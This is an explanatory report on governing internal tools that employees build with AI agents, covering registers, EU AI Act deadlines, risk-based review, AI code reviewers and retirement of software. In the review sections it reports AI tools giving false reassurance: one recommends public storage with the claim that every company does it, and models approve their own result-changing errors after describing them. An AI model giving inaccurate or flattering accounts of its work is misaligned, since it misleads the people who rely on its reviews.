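Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with narrow permissions, according to Enterprise Security Tech. However, this does not help IT find software that never received an identity, such as the analyst's script.

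### Do registers stay complete?

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since the early 2020s, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to publish these lists every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked several of the lists.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agencies' lists of AI uses, which included about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development, and two included projects that the agencies later decided were not AI. These figures describe the quality of the entries but don't show how many uses the agencies left out.

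Later audits found omissions as well. The Internal Revenue Service listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 126 entries lacked information on how the use would benefit the agency. The list also left out several AI tools that, according to officials, the agency had obtained under contract to help build criminal cases. GAO recommended that the agency check the quality of entries, review existing contracts and tell staff more clearly what they have to list, and the agency agreed.

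The Small Business Administration published no list of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024. One reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, was that officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had nothing to report. The agency's first list appeared in March 2026 and contained seven uses, according to MeriTalk. The wholesaler's analyst could also wrongly believe she has nothing to report, because she thinks of her dashboard as a page of charts and may not realise that it counts as a system.

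What the lists cover also keeps growing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. At that rate, an annual list would be out of date within months, and small agent-built tools can multiply faster than government projects.

These federal agencies had a legal duty, assigned staff and outside auditors, and their lists still had gaps. A company that relies on its employees to report every script will probably do worse. Registering software automatically might work better, but the federal lists don't provide evidence for that, because officials compiled them from what their offices declared.

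A company can check its register by starting from the logs. The wholesaler could randomly choose 50 keys used last month and count how many lead to a current entry with an owner who still works there. If only 30 do, the register covers roughly 60% of the keys in use. An audit that starts from the register's entries would never find the other 20.

### What EU law requires, and when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions. It does not require companies to register every internal script. The dashboard probably falls outside the Act altogether because it only adds up orders by fixed rules. A tool that uses a model to rank job applicants could well be high-risk, even if a personnel manager had an agent build it in an afternoon for her own team.

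The date for these duties is no longer 2 August 2026, though many guides still give it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
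| AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act kept their August 2026 date, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

The amendment also kept a registration duty that the European Commission had wanted to remove. A provider may decide that a system in one of the high-risk areas is exempt because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Cooley explains that the provider must still register the system in an EU database, though through a simpler procedure. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own use may count as the provider, so an employee could create this duty without the legal department knowing.

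Companies also still have a duty under the Act to support their staff's understanding of AI, though its terms are softer than before. Canale and Soulis suggest that a notice explaining the company's AI policy when someone uses an agent would help meet this duty but would not be enough on its own.

Most companies can prepare for December 2027 by finding out which internal tools use a model to help make decisions about people. They can identify these tools from the register if each entry records whether the tool uses a model and what its output is for. DORA already requires financial firms in the EU to identify the tools their staff build, with or without AI.

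## Reviewing agent-built software in proportion to its risk

A register shows central IT which tools exist, but someone still has to decide which to review. Suppose the wholesaler's employees build 100 new tools a month and a reviewer needs four hours to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 400 hours a month, or full-time work for two or three people. Full reviews of only the riskiest 10% would take 40 hours, or a week's work for one person.

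Some companies already have more to review than that. Veho's *From request queue to 765 business apps* (2026) describes a platform where employees of the American delivery company use an AI agent to build internal apps. During 12 days in June, the platform's automated reviewer processed 2,528 reviews of changes to those apps. At 15 minutes per review, people would have needed more than 600 hours. Veho's page about its engineering teams still lists how to review apps "at a volume no team could read line by line" as an open question.

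### Sorting tools into risk classes

Five facts largely determine how much harm a tool could do.

| Question | Lower risk | Higher risk | The analyst's dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it handle? | Public or routine figures | Health, pay, bank or customer details | Orders, perhaps with customers' names |
| Can it change records? | It only reads | It edits records or sends money | Depends on the key's rights |
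| How many people use it? | Its builder | Whole departments | 15 |
| Who can reach it? | Staff who sign in | Anyone on the internet | Anyone with the address |
| What depends on it? | Nothing | Other systems or daily work | Perhaps some spreadsheets |

A tool's highest-risk answer should determine its risk class, because averaging the answers would hide it. *Internal Tools*, a guide by the software firm Redwerk, points out that a tool that triggers billing or writes to customer records can do serious damage even if only three people use it.

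InterWorks' *Deploying Secure AI Apps at Scale* (2026) describes a simpler scheme that sorts apps mainly by audience. An app that never leaves its builder's machine needs essentially no oversight. For an app that other staff use, an AI system reviews the code and an independent developer oversees the review. A person must review the code of any app for clients or the public, with more scrutiny if the data is sensitive. Audience is easy to establish but doesn't always reflect an app's risk. A script that only its author runs could still delete every order in the database if her login allows it.

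The dashboard belongs in the high-risk class because strangers can open it. If central IT puts the page behind a company sign-in and replaces the key with one that can only read weekly totals, the dashboard moves to a lower-risk class. Those two changes probably take less time than a full review.

### When the class is wrong

Suppose 10 of the wholesaler's 100 new tools each month need a full review, but central IT classifies tools from a questionnaire, and the builders of two of those 10 underestimate the risk. Two high-risk tools then go into use without a full review every month, or 24 a year.

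Spot checks would reveal this only slowly. Reviewers already fully check the eight tools that central IT correctly classified as dangerous. If they also checked five of the other 92 at random each month, which would take another 20 hours, they would have an 11% chance of including at least one of the two misclassified tools. Over a year, they would probably catch one or two of the 24. That might be enough to show that the questionnaire isn't working, but most of the misclassified tools would stay in use. As with register entries, it is safer to take the answers from system records where possible.

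A tool that was classified correctly can also become riskier as more people use it. Veho saw apps begin as one person's experiment and become part of a team's daily work before anyone had decided who would support them. Redwerk argues that bugs do less harm in a small group, because somebody notices them within an hour, and that this protection disappears once the whole company uses the tool.

A platform can automatically reopen a tool's risk classification when the tool reaches 20 users, asks for write access or becomes public. It can't tell from its logs that a colleague has started copying a dashboard's totals into a bonus calculation, so the owner also has to confirm from time to time that the classification is still correct. Somebody has to check that owners do this. GSA's policy required annual reviews of its bots, but nobody completed them.

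### Approval before release, or limits on a platform

Some people want every tool to pass a review before colleagues can use it. An engineering director interviewed in BetaNews' *How to safely bring vibe coding to the enterprise* says generated apps "should pass through the same controls as human-written ones". In SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real*, the security consultant Tracey Hannan-Jones argues that the danger comes when code "goes to production without adequate scrutiny", not from AI coding itself.

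MindStudio's *Who Reviews the Apps Your Employees Build?*, a vendor's article, recommends that a platform or governance team check every internal app for correctness, access and the damage a fault could do. It acknowledges that nobody can read all the code, and proposes that reviewers read a plain-language plan of each app instead. A plan is quick to read, but the code may not follow it. Any reviewer would have approved the dashboard's plan, which would have been to "add up the week's orders by region".

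Others prefer automatic limits, with checks after release. In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding*, Lenny Zeltser calls for "guardrails, not gates". He argues that approval fails because non-developers build outside the workflows where a reviewer could stop them. He cites Etsy, where developers released code dozens of times a day and the security team learned to use that speed to fix vulnerabilities within minutes.

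In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) explain why such limits have to be more than instructions to an agent. Their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks was turning an employee's prototype for assembling marketing videos into a tool for wider use. An AI tool recommended making the file storage public and, when challenged, replied that every company does it. In another case, the AI-suggested set-up let a program's account create access tokens for systems far beyond its task. People caught both problems only because they asked the right question. Koul and colleagues therefore want automated checks that block any release with public storage, exposed keys or overly broad permissions.

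| Problem | Approval before release | Platform limits and later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Page open to strangers | A reviewer finds it by testing the page | A sign-in in front of every app prevents it |
| Key with too many rights | A reviewer finds it by looking up the key | A platform that issues narrow keys prevents it |
| Wrong formula | A reviewer who knows the work may notice | It usually remains until a user notices |
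| Tool that grows | Approval covers only the first version | Usage records can trigger a new review |
| Tool built elsewhere | Nobody submits it | The limits don't apply |

Approval also takes up builders' time. At first, Veho stopped a release whenever its automated reviewer reported a fault it rated as blocking. Builders usually waited if the review took less than ten minutes, but longer delays often turned into hours because people started something else and forgot to come back. Veho now stops a release only for sign-in failures and bugs that could show data to the wrong person, and presents many other findings as advice. Veho gives no figures for these delays, but the change makes sense for ordinary internal tools.

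Approval before use is still better where a later check would come too late. The wholesaler can correct a chart, but it may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis. Two people should therefore approve any tool that makes payments, handles health data or feeds the financial accounts before it is used. One should understand the technology, and the other should know what the results should be. A company that requires this only for such tools can probably find the reviewers.

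### An audit of the dashboard

An auditor can examine the analyst's dashboard by answering five questions, mostly without reading code. She first asks who owns it, because somebody has to agree to any changes. The record of who received the database key leads to the analyst, who now works in purchasing, so the head of sales names a new owner and a deputy. If nobody in sales wants the dashboard, the auditor can skip the remaining repairs and recommend switching it off.

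Next, she checks what the dashboard can reach by looking up its key's rights in the database. Suppose the key can delete orders as well as read them. She opens the page on a personal phone without signing in and sees the regional totals. Both faults are urgent, so central IT restricts the page and replaces the key with a read-only one before she continues.

To check the results, the auditor calculates some weekly totals herself, directly from the orders. She chooses weeks before and after the finance team renamed two product categories. The totals for a week in February match. For a week in June, the dashboard shows €182,000 for the northern region, but she gets €214,000. Orders in the two renamed categories come to exactly the missing €32,000, so the script has apparently been leaving them out. She reads the script only after finding this, to confirm the cause and see how it treats returned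 goods. The finance team has to decide which treatment of returns is correct.

The logs show what the dashboard has done. The auditor checks the database log for changes to orders, unusually large downloads, and any use of the key from an unfamiliar computer. The hosting company's log may show whether strangers opened the page. If the logs go back only 90 days, she should record the earlier months as unknown.

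Finally, she asks the 14 colleagues what they use the totals for, and checks the page's log for other users. Repairing the script won't correct sales targets that a manager has already set from the June figures, so someone has to tell him. The register entry then lists the new owner, the corrected risk class and a date for the next review.

### Security faults and wrong answers

The open page and the powerful key are security faults, while the missing categories are an error in business logic. The program runs as written, but it no longer matches how the company classifies its products. A scanner, which searches code or a running app for known kinds of weakness, might well find the key in the file, but it can't detect that the finance team renamed two categories.

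*From Localhost to Launched*, from the financial technology company Block, describes such an error. During a pilot of the company's platform for internal apps, an employee shared a measurement dashboard with clean charts that showed a steady rise. The trend was wrong because of a subtle flaw in how the app sampled the data, and none of the platform's checks caught it. Block responded by making it easier to connect apps to authoritative company data and by adding a test framework to every new app, though someone still has to supply the correct answers for the tests to check against.

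Some business-logic errors are also security faults. For example, a customer viewing her order 1001 in a web app might be able to see somebody else's order 1002 by changing the number in the address. The fault is a missing check, so nothing in the code looks dangerous. Traditional scanners are poor at finding such faults. *Anota* (2025) reports that two scanners that analyse code missed many business-logic vulnerabilities. A third, which tests running apps, missed several because it could not distinguish permission to read from permission to write.

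Language models find more of these faults but also raise many false alarms. In *LogicScan* (2026), a model working alone found 51% of the business-logic flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain, but only 18% of its reports were correct. A system built for the purpose found 83% of the flaws in one set of contracts, and 67% of its reports were correct. Smart contracts are a favourable case, though, because many of them follow similar financial rules, while the wholesaler's product categories are specific to its business.

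### How well AI systems review code

A reviewer's usefulness depends on the share of faults it finds and the share of its reports that are false alarms. In 2025, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* tested the two coding agents on 11 large open-source applications, and more than four in five of their reports were false alarms. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives*, a later test with newer models, found far fewer false alarms, but the models still missed most of the known vulnerabilities.

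Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied software defects in general in *CR-Bench-v2*. They asked AI reviewers to comment on 174 changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect.

| Test | AI reviewer | Known faults found | False alarms among reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Not measured | 86% |
| Semgrep, 2025 | Codex with o4-mini | Not measured | 82% |
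| Semgrep, later test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.6% | 29% |
| Semgrep, later test | GPT-5.5 | 9.2% | 31% |
| Semgrep, later test | Semgrep's product, using Opus 4.8 | 43.5% | 31% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Two best agents | 33% to 34% | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | Not measured, but 78% of comments were useful |

Semgrep sells the product that did best in its own test. Still, the same model found over three times as many faults when run inside that product as it did with a prompt alone, which suggests that the surrounding software matters a great deal. Gemini Code Assist could seem better than it is, because a team reading its mostly useful comments would not notice the defects it missed.

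Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide alone whether to accept a change. Their figures don't quite establish this, because a single person inspecting code also finds only 20% to 40% of errors. The test was also hard, since the projects had already accepted all of these changes, presumably after somebody had looked at them. The best agents found nearly half of the high-severity defects. All of these tests used models that their developers have since replaced, so current systems probably do better.

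AI reviewers also reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often judged correct programs to be faulty, and did so more often when the prompt asked them to explain and correct the problems. After InterWorks' AI reviewers had dealt with the serious faults in an app, they kept finding smaller ones and eventually reported false problems whose "repair" would have broken it. InterWorks now limits later rounds to checking earlier repairs and looking for remaining critical faults.

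### Does a model miss its own faults?

If the analyst's agent reviewed its own script, it might repeat the mistake it made when writing. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to update short programs from an old version of Python, in which dividing 5 by 2 gives 2, to a newer one, in which it gives 2.5. A careless update still runs but gives different answers. In 262 cases where a model had silently changed a program's results in this or a similar way, it approved its own work 32% of the time. Several models never approved such an error, but one approved every one it made. In some cases that model correctly described the difference between the two versions and then concluded that nothing had changed.

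*Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs with proven security vulnerabilities, and they identified 79% of them as vulnerable. The models evidently had the information needed to avoid many of these faults but did not use it when writing the code. Neither experiment shows that a different model would have done better.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the advantage may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original model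 reviewing its own work.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that having a second model review code can do harm. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a reviewer then returned either the original or a corrected version of each, without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex with GPT-5.5 |
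|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it corrected 3 programs and broke 13 working ones. Yet Codex improved its own drafts considerably, so a model can find some of its own faults. When choosing a reviewer, a company should probably put the model's strength ahead of whether it comes from a different developer. The reviewer should report faults instead of quietly rewriting the program, and somebody should rerun the tests after any repair.

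*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can entirely replace human reviewers. It acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, so it proposes requiring several different agents to agree before a change is accepted. This would catch more faults in the code, but it would not have prevented the errors in the dashboard's totals, because the script was presumably correct until the finance team renamed the categories.

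### Companies that let everyone build

Several companies have built platforms that let employees without programming experience publish internal apps. The companies' own engineers describe the results, so the accounts are detailed about design but probably favourable.

| Company | What the platform controls | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Sign-in, keys, permitted data sources | Well over 1,000 apps about three months after launch; four in five users are not engineers |
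| Veho | Sign-in, automated review, access to company data | 765 business apps under five months after launch, 633 of which had gone live at least once |
| Shopify | Staff-only access, keys, a fixed set of features | More than 50,000 sites; over half of employees have built one |
| InterWorks | Sign-in, hosting, a catalogue of apps | Non-developers have released basic apps in less than a day |

Veho built its first version in three days, and the launch exposed a weakness. Each app handled company sign-in in its own code and was directly reachable over the internet, so a mistake in that code could have let strangers in. The following week, Veho put a gateway in front of all the apps to check visitors first.

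The clothing-rental company airCloset also assumes that an app's code may be wrong. Tsuji, in *Bridging 'I Want to Build' and 'I Want to Publish Safely'*, describes four limits that work regardless of what the agent writes. Visitors must sign in before reaching any app. An agent can change or delete only its own user's apps, because the server takes the user's name from their login. Each app's data has its own place in a database separate from the company's other systems, and the account that runs the apps has no rights outside that area.

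These limits would contain almost any security fault in the analyst's script, but they would also stop the script from reading the sales database. Somebody would have to copy the orders in, and the copies might go out of date. Veho's first version also had no access to company data. In the following weeks, the company added a supervised connection that all apps could use, so builders would not have to create one for each app.

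Shopify accepts more disorder in return for simplicity. Every site on its platform, Quick, is open to all employees, and sites have no owners, so any employee can replace a colleague's site by uploading new files. The platform's engineers refuse requests for scheduled jobs and custom server programs. On Quick, the analyst's page could have drawn its figures from the company's data warehouse without storing a key in a file, and nobody outside the company could have opened it. But nobody would have been responsible for correcting the totals, and a site with salary data would be visible to the whole company.

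Veho gave apps co-owners because people go on leave and change jobs. Its 765 business apps have 175 primary owners, which is hard to reconcile with a claim on Veho's engineering page that more than 700 non-engineers ship apps. Some of those non-engineers may be co-owners, or the figure may be a count of apps rather than people.

None of these companies reports how many of its apps have exposed data or given wrong results, or how often such faults occurred before the platform existed. Veho could find out part of this by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of the changes that its automated reviewer passed in June and count the serious faults the reviewer missed.

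## Retiring agent-built software and revoking its access

An audit can end with a decision to remove a tool. At the wholesaler, that would happen if nobody in sales agreed to take over the analyst's dashboard. Organisations tend to keep software long after they stop needing it, though a page of charts should be easy to switch off. When Microsoft began moving its computers to the cloud, about 15% of them were unused, while its engineers had expected to find only a small number, according to the company's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*.

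### Why unused software stays

The wholesaler's dashboard costs little or nothing to run. Its nightly job needs very little computing and the hosting may be free, so no bill prompts a manager to ask what the dashboard is for. Removing it, however, would take somebody's time. Google's book on its engineering practices describes the same imbalance in larger systems, where the cost of a team to remove an old system is easier to see than the cost of leaving it alone.

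Finding out who depends on a tool is also difficult. According to Google's book, the more users a system has, the more likely it is that some of them use it in ways nobody foresaw. An administrator will be blamed if deleting the dashboard breaks a bonus calculation, but not for leaving it running. Asking the owner may not help much. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that server owners typically said they needed their servers, and describes some of these answers as "asset hoarding".

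To study how managers decide to give up a system, Brent Furneaux and Michael Wade interviewed decision makers and then surveyed senior IT managers at American and Canadian organisations (*An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, 2011). Managers were more inclined to replace a system if it lacked capabilities they needed, support was hard to get, or it had few technical links to other systems. Past investment in the system did not significantly deter them.

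*Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (Furneaux and Wade, 2017), a later survey of 112 senior managers, found that the risks of replacing a system did deter them. Those risks were higher for complex systems and for systems that had received more investment, so past investment may matter after all by making replacement riskier.

These findings suggest the wholesaler would drop the dashboard quickly, since it is simple, has no support and took an afternoon to build. But the surveys measured managers' intentions towards systems they knew about, and no manager at the wholesaler has considered whether to keep the dashboard. Something has to prompt the decision, such as the departure of the dashboard's owner, a fall in use or an expiry date.

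### Taking the dashboard down in steps

The timings below are invented, and a company could shorten them for a tool with one user.

| Day | Step | What happens to the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect | The personnel system reports that the analyst has moved, and central IT checks who still opens the page |
| 1 | Notify | The analyst, the head of sales and recent visitors receive a switch-off date and the name of someone to contact |
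| 15 | Switch off reversibly | Central IT disables the key, pauses the job and replaces the charts with a notice |
| 15 to 60 | Watch | Central IT collects complaints and looks for failed attempts to use the key |
| 60 | Revoke | Central IT permanently cancels the key and any other access that only the dashboard used |
| 60 | Keep records | Central IT saves the script, the register entry and any figures the company must keep |
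| 61 | Delete | Central IT removes the job, the page, the stored totals and the remaining copies of the script |

The dashboard's nightly job can make it look busy even if nobody has opened the page for months. Google had a similar problem when it looked for unused code, because its automatic tests kept running code that nobody otherwise used. It therefore ignores test runs when deciding whether code is still in use, according to a post on its testing blog (Norman, 2023). Central IT should likewise measure the dashboard's use by counting visits to the page, not runs of the job.

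Microsoft's engineers called their version of the reversible switch-off a "scream test". A server that seemed idle first showed a message asking its user to contact IT. A week later it began restarting every four hours, and a week after that it stopped working. In the fourth week, IT asked for permission to remove it. Central IT could reverse any stage quickly by moving the server to a different group in the company's directory. Microsoft reports that it put 15,000 servers through this process in seven months, got a response for 98% of them within 30 days, and decommissioned 7,000.

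Central IT may not be able to reach the dashboard's job or page, because the job could be on a laptop and the page in a personal hosting account. But central IT runs the sales database, so it can disable the script's key wherever the script is. It should disable the key before cancelling it, because it can restore a disabled key in a minute if the warehouse needs it. If a key can delete orders or has already leaked, central IT should disable it at once instead of giving two weeks' notice.

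Disabling the key may not prompt any complaints. If the script fails quietly, the page will keep showing last week's totals, and the 14 colleagues may not notice for some time. If central IT can't change the page to warn them, it should tell them directly. Some users will miss even a clear notice, since a colleague who opens the page once a quarter has about an even chance of not opening it during the 45 days. When Google retires a system, it announces planned outages that grow longer as the removal date approaches. These often reveal other systems whose owners did not know they depended on the old one.

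The order of deletion matters too. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) points out that if engineers delete data before the code that writes it, the code may create new data that they then have to delete. For example, if central IT deleted the dashboard's stored totals but left the job running, the job would recreate them the next day.

Sometimes an old system needs more attention before a company can remove it. In *Intensifying to cease*, Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019) studied four software companies that were replacing the technology under their products. The companies sometimes had to strengthen their commitment to the old system temporarily to avoid dropping it too early. If sales will get an official report in two months, it may be worth correcting the dashboard's missing categories now, even though central IT is about to delete the dashboard, because a colleague may otherwise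 build another one to fill the gap.

### Why the key has to go too

If central IT deletes the dashboard's page, job and script but leaves its key active, the dashboard looks retired, but the key, its most dangerous part, still works. Copies of the key may remain in a laptop backup, at the hosting company or in the agent's saved conversations. The key also becomes harder to find. An administrator could have traced it through the nightly requests, but those have stopped.

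Cloudflare, which provides security and network services for websites, left four such credentials active after intruders stole them in October 2023 through a breach at Okta, which handled its sign-ins. According to Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, an intruder used the credentials, one access token and three service accounts, to reach an internal server and read some documentation that November. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Cloudflare as saying it had mistakenly believed they were unused. The credentials would have given the intruder the same access even if Cloudflare had not been using them.

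Many companies leave leaked keys active. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed keys, retested credentials that it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The company tested the keys itself, so this is good evidence about leaked keys, but it doesn't show how many forgotten keys companies have internally. GitGuardian blames a fear of causing outages, which is plausible because a key's owner often can't tell what else relies on it.

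Giving each tool its own key removes most of that uncertainty, and avoids the problem GSA had with software robots that shared an account.

### Expiry by default

All of this depends on somebody starting the process. A company can avoid that by giving every tool an end date when an employee builds it. The tool then stops on that date unless its owner renews it. The Tor Project, which develops software for anonymous browsing, adopted this rule for its servers after some had been left without a proper owner. Its *Manage the lifecycle of systems* describes an expiry date one or two years ahead. The owner gets an email shortly before that date, and if they don't answer, the administrators deactivate the server. They can easily undo this.

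Agent-built tools need to be reviewed for retirement sooner than other software because people build them faster and often need them only briefly. Suppose employees create 40 tools a month and need each one for six months on average. About 240 tools (40 × 6) are needed at any time. If nobody removes any, 1,440 tools (40 × 36) exist after three years, and about 1,200 of them are no longer needed.

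Now suppose each tool expires after 90 days unless its owner renews it, and owners renew only what they still use. On average, a tool stops being useful halfway between renewal dates, so it remains for another 45 days, or 1.5 months. The company therefore has about 40 × 1.5 = 60 unneeded tools at any time, out of 300 in total. A shorter period leaves fewer unneeded tools but requires owners to make renewal decisions more often.

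| Renewal period | Unneeded tools at any time | Renewal decisions per month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 | 260 |
| 90 days | 60 | 100 |
| 180 days | 120 | 60 |

These figures assume that employees build tools at a steady rate, that a tool is equally likely to become unneeded at any point between renewal dates, that owners correctly judge whether a tool is still needed, and that expired tools stop running immediately. If the company kept expired tools switched off for 45 days before deleting them, it would have about 60 more tools in storage, but their keys would no longer work.

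With 90-day renewal, 40 of the 300 tools (about 13%) expire each month. That is close to the 15% removal rate in the better-controlled case of Canale and Soulis's growth model.

### Owners who renew everything

The assumption most likely to fail is that owners judge correctly. Renewing takes one click, while letting a tool expire carries a small risk that its owner will need it next week. Suppose the owners of one in five new tools renew every time without checking whether the tool is still needed. They add eight tools a month that never expire, which makes 288 after three years, of which about 48 are in use and 240 are not. The careful owners have another 48 unneeded tools, bringing the company's total to 288 instead of 60, and that total keeps rising by eight a month.

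A company could make renewal harder for tools that appear unused. The owner of a tool that colleagues opened 200 times last month should be able to renew it with one click. If nobody opened it, the owner should have to explain in a sentence why it must continue, and somebody else should read a sample of these explanations. Charging each department a small monthly fee per tool might also help, because the department's manager would have a reason to ask what the tools are for.

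When a tool's owner leaves, there may be nobody to receive the renewal notice, so the deputy listed in the register should take over, or the former owner's manager if there is no deputy. A manager who inherits 30 scripts is unlikely to understand them, so she should own them only temporarily, perhaps for 30 days, while she finds a new owner for each tool or lets it expire.

An orphan that people still use is harder to deal with. If central IT let it expire, 14 colleagues would lose the tool just because the analyst changed jobs. Google has found that old projects with users but no owner rarely disappear on their own, and that it needs people whose main job is to remove them. A smaller company could have one person spend a day a month finding new owners or replacements for these tools.

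### Automatic clean-up at Netflix, Google and Meta

Some large technology companies let software find and remove what nobody uses. The figures below come from the companies' own accounts.

| Programme | How it recognises disuse | Safeguards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's Janitor Monkey | For example, a storage volume that no machine has used for 30 days | The owner gets an email and two days' notice, and can mark exceptions | More than 5,000 cloud resources deleted in a year |
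| Google's Sensenmann | A program has not run for a long time, or no program uses a piece of code | Engineers review deletions, can list exceptions and can restore code | Nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google deleted |
| Meta's SCARF, for code | No live code or traffic leads to it | Engineers review most deletions; a text search looks for missed references | More than 100 million lines deleted in five years |
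| Meta's SCARF, for data | No code refers to it and no live service reads it | The system gives notice, blocks access before deletion, and can often use backups | 12.8 million types of data removed in a year |

CIO's *Netflix open sources Janitor Monkey* describes the 30-day rule and the two days' notice. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) quotes Netflix engineers saying it is "pretty easy to lose track" of cloud resources. Janitor Monkey's successor, Netflix's *Swabbie*, rechecks each resource just before deleting it, in case somebody has started using it since the notice.

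Google's automated system Sensenmann sends out more than 1,000 proposed code deletions a week. Norman reports an estimate that its maintenance savings are tens of times the investment in it. Some engineers do not welcome automatic proposals to delete their code, so the team puts a lot of work into explaining each one.

Meta's system is more aggressive with data. It notifies the responsible team but doesn't wait for an answer, according to the company's *Automating data removal* (2023). After a set time it blocks all reading and writing to test what deletion would do, and later it deletes the data, so owners can't keep data merely by ignoring a message. The system is more cautious with code, but Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) acknowledges that some mistaken deletions have reached live services. It does not say how many, and neither Google nor Netflix reports an error rate, so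 these accounts are better evidence that automatic removal is possible on a large scale than of how safe it is.

These programmes also depended on information that most companies lack. Google keeps its code in one shared repository, maps which programs use which pieces of it, and records when internal programs run, even on employees' workstations. Meta combines a similar map with counts of how often live services read each type of data. The wholesaler has no such map, and its scripts may be spread across a laptop, a personal hosting account and an agent's scheduled instructions.

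Janitor Monkey would be the easiest to copy, because a cloud provider can already list a customer's machines and storage. It would miss scripts on employees' laptops. But if employees publish their tools through a company hosting service, the service can record page visits, job runs and key use, which is enough for simple clean-up rules.

Agents could do some of the removal work. DoorDash, a delivery company, built a system that removes outdated feature flags, which are switches in the code that turn features on or off. It produced usable changes for 45 of the 50 most recent flags it processed, at an average cost of $4.79 each. DoorDash designed it to leave a job unfinished rather than break working code. An agent that retires internal tools should have the same priority, because central IT can finish a partial clean-up more easily than it can recover deleted records.

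### Year-end jobs and records nobody reads

A rule that removes tools unused for 90 days would remove a script that closes the accounts every January before its next run, so the register should record how often each tool is supposed to run. Microsoft made exceptions in its scream test for servers that are idle by design, such as those kept for disaster recovery. It used automation to run seasonal machines only when they were needed.

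The wholesaler could treat a year-end script similarly by storing the code and disabling its key until December. Storing the script costs almost nothing, and it can't read any data while its key is disabled. Meta argues that it is usually better to rebuild a feature for an event that happens every few years than to maintain unused code in between. Agents make rebuilding easier, but a year-end script may contain accounting rules that nobody remembers, and a mistake would appear when the finance team has the least time to fix it. If the wholesaler keeps the old script and last year's results, the team can check a new version against them.

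Tax and accounting rules generally require businesses to keep certain records for years, even if nobody uses them. A refund record kept for a tax inspector may never be read, so a clean-up program that deletes records based only on use would remove it. Keeping everything is also risky, because the EU's data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

Deleting the sales dashboard would lose no orders, because they remain in the sales database. But if managers set bonuses from its totals, the wholesaler may need a copy of the figures to explain a disputed payment. Deleting the clerk's returns page is riskier, because its own database may hold the only record of a refund. Someone who knows the company's retention rules should decide what to save before central IT deletes the page.

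### What agent platforms offer

As of 2026, an agent in Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can have its own identity and a sponsor, a person responsible for it. An administrator can give the agent access that ends on a set date. According to Microsoft, Entra warns the sponsor, who can ask for an extension, but if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access automatically. This is the right default because the access ends even if nobody remembers the agent, but it applies only when an administrator has set an end date.

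Microsoft's admin centre also has a rule for when an owner leaves, which finds agents without a valid owner and assigns them to the former owner's manager. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) notes that the rule works only for agents made with Microsoft's Agent Builder, and only if the company directory names a manager. Agents made in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, need a separate procedure, and Microsoft requires the new owner to have a licence and belong to the environment where the agent runs.

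Entra can also email managers and co-sponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves, although Microsoft lists these emails as a preview feature. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that responsibility for the agents passes on "silently" if a company doesn't set up the emails. The register would then show a valid sponsor who might not know about the agents.

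Administrators should block an agent before deleting it and wait to see whether anyone complains (a "scream test"), because they can reverse a block but not a deletion. Microsoft says deletion removes the agent from the inventory along with all associated files, so administrators should first save any records the company needs.

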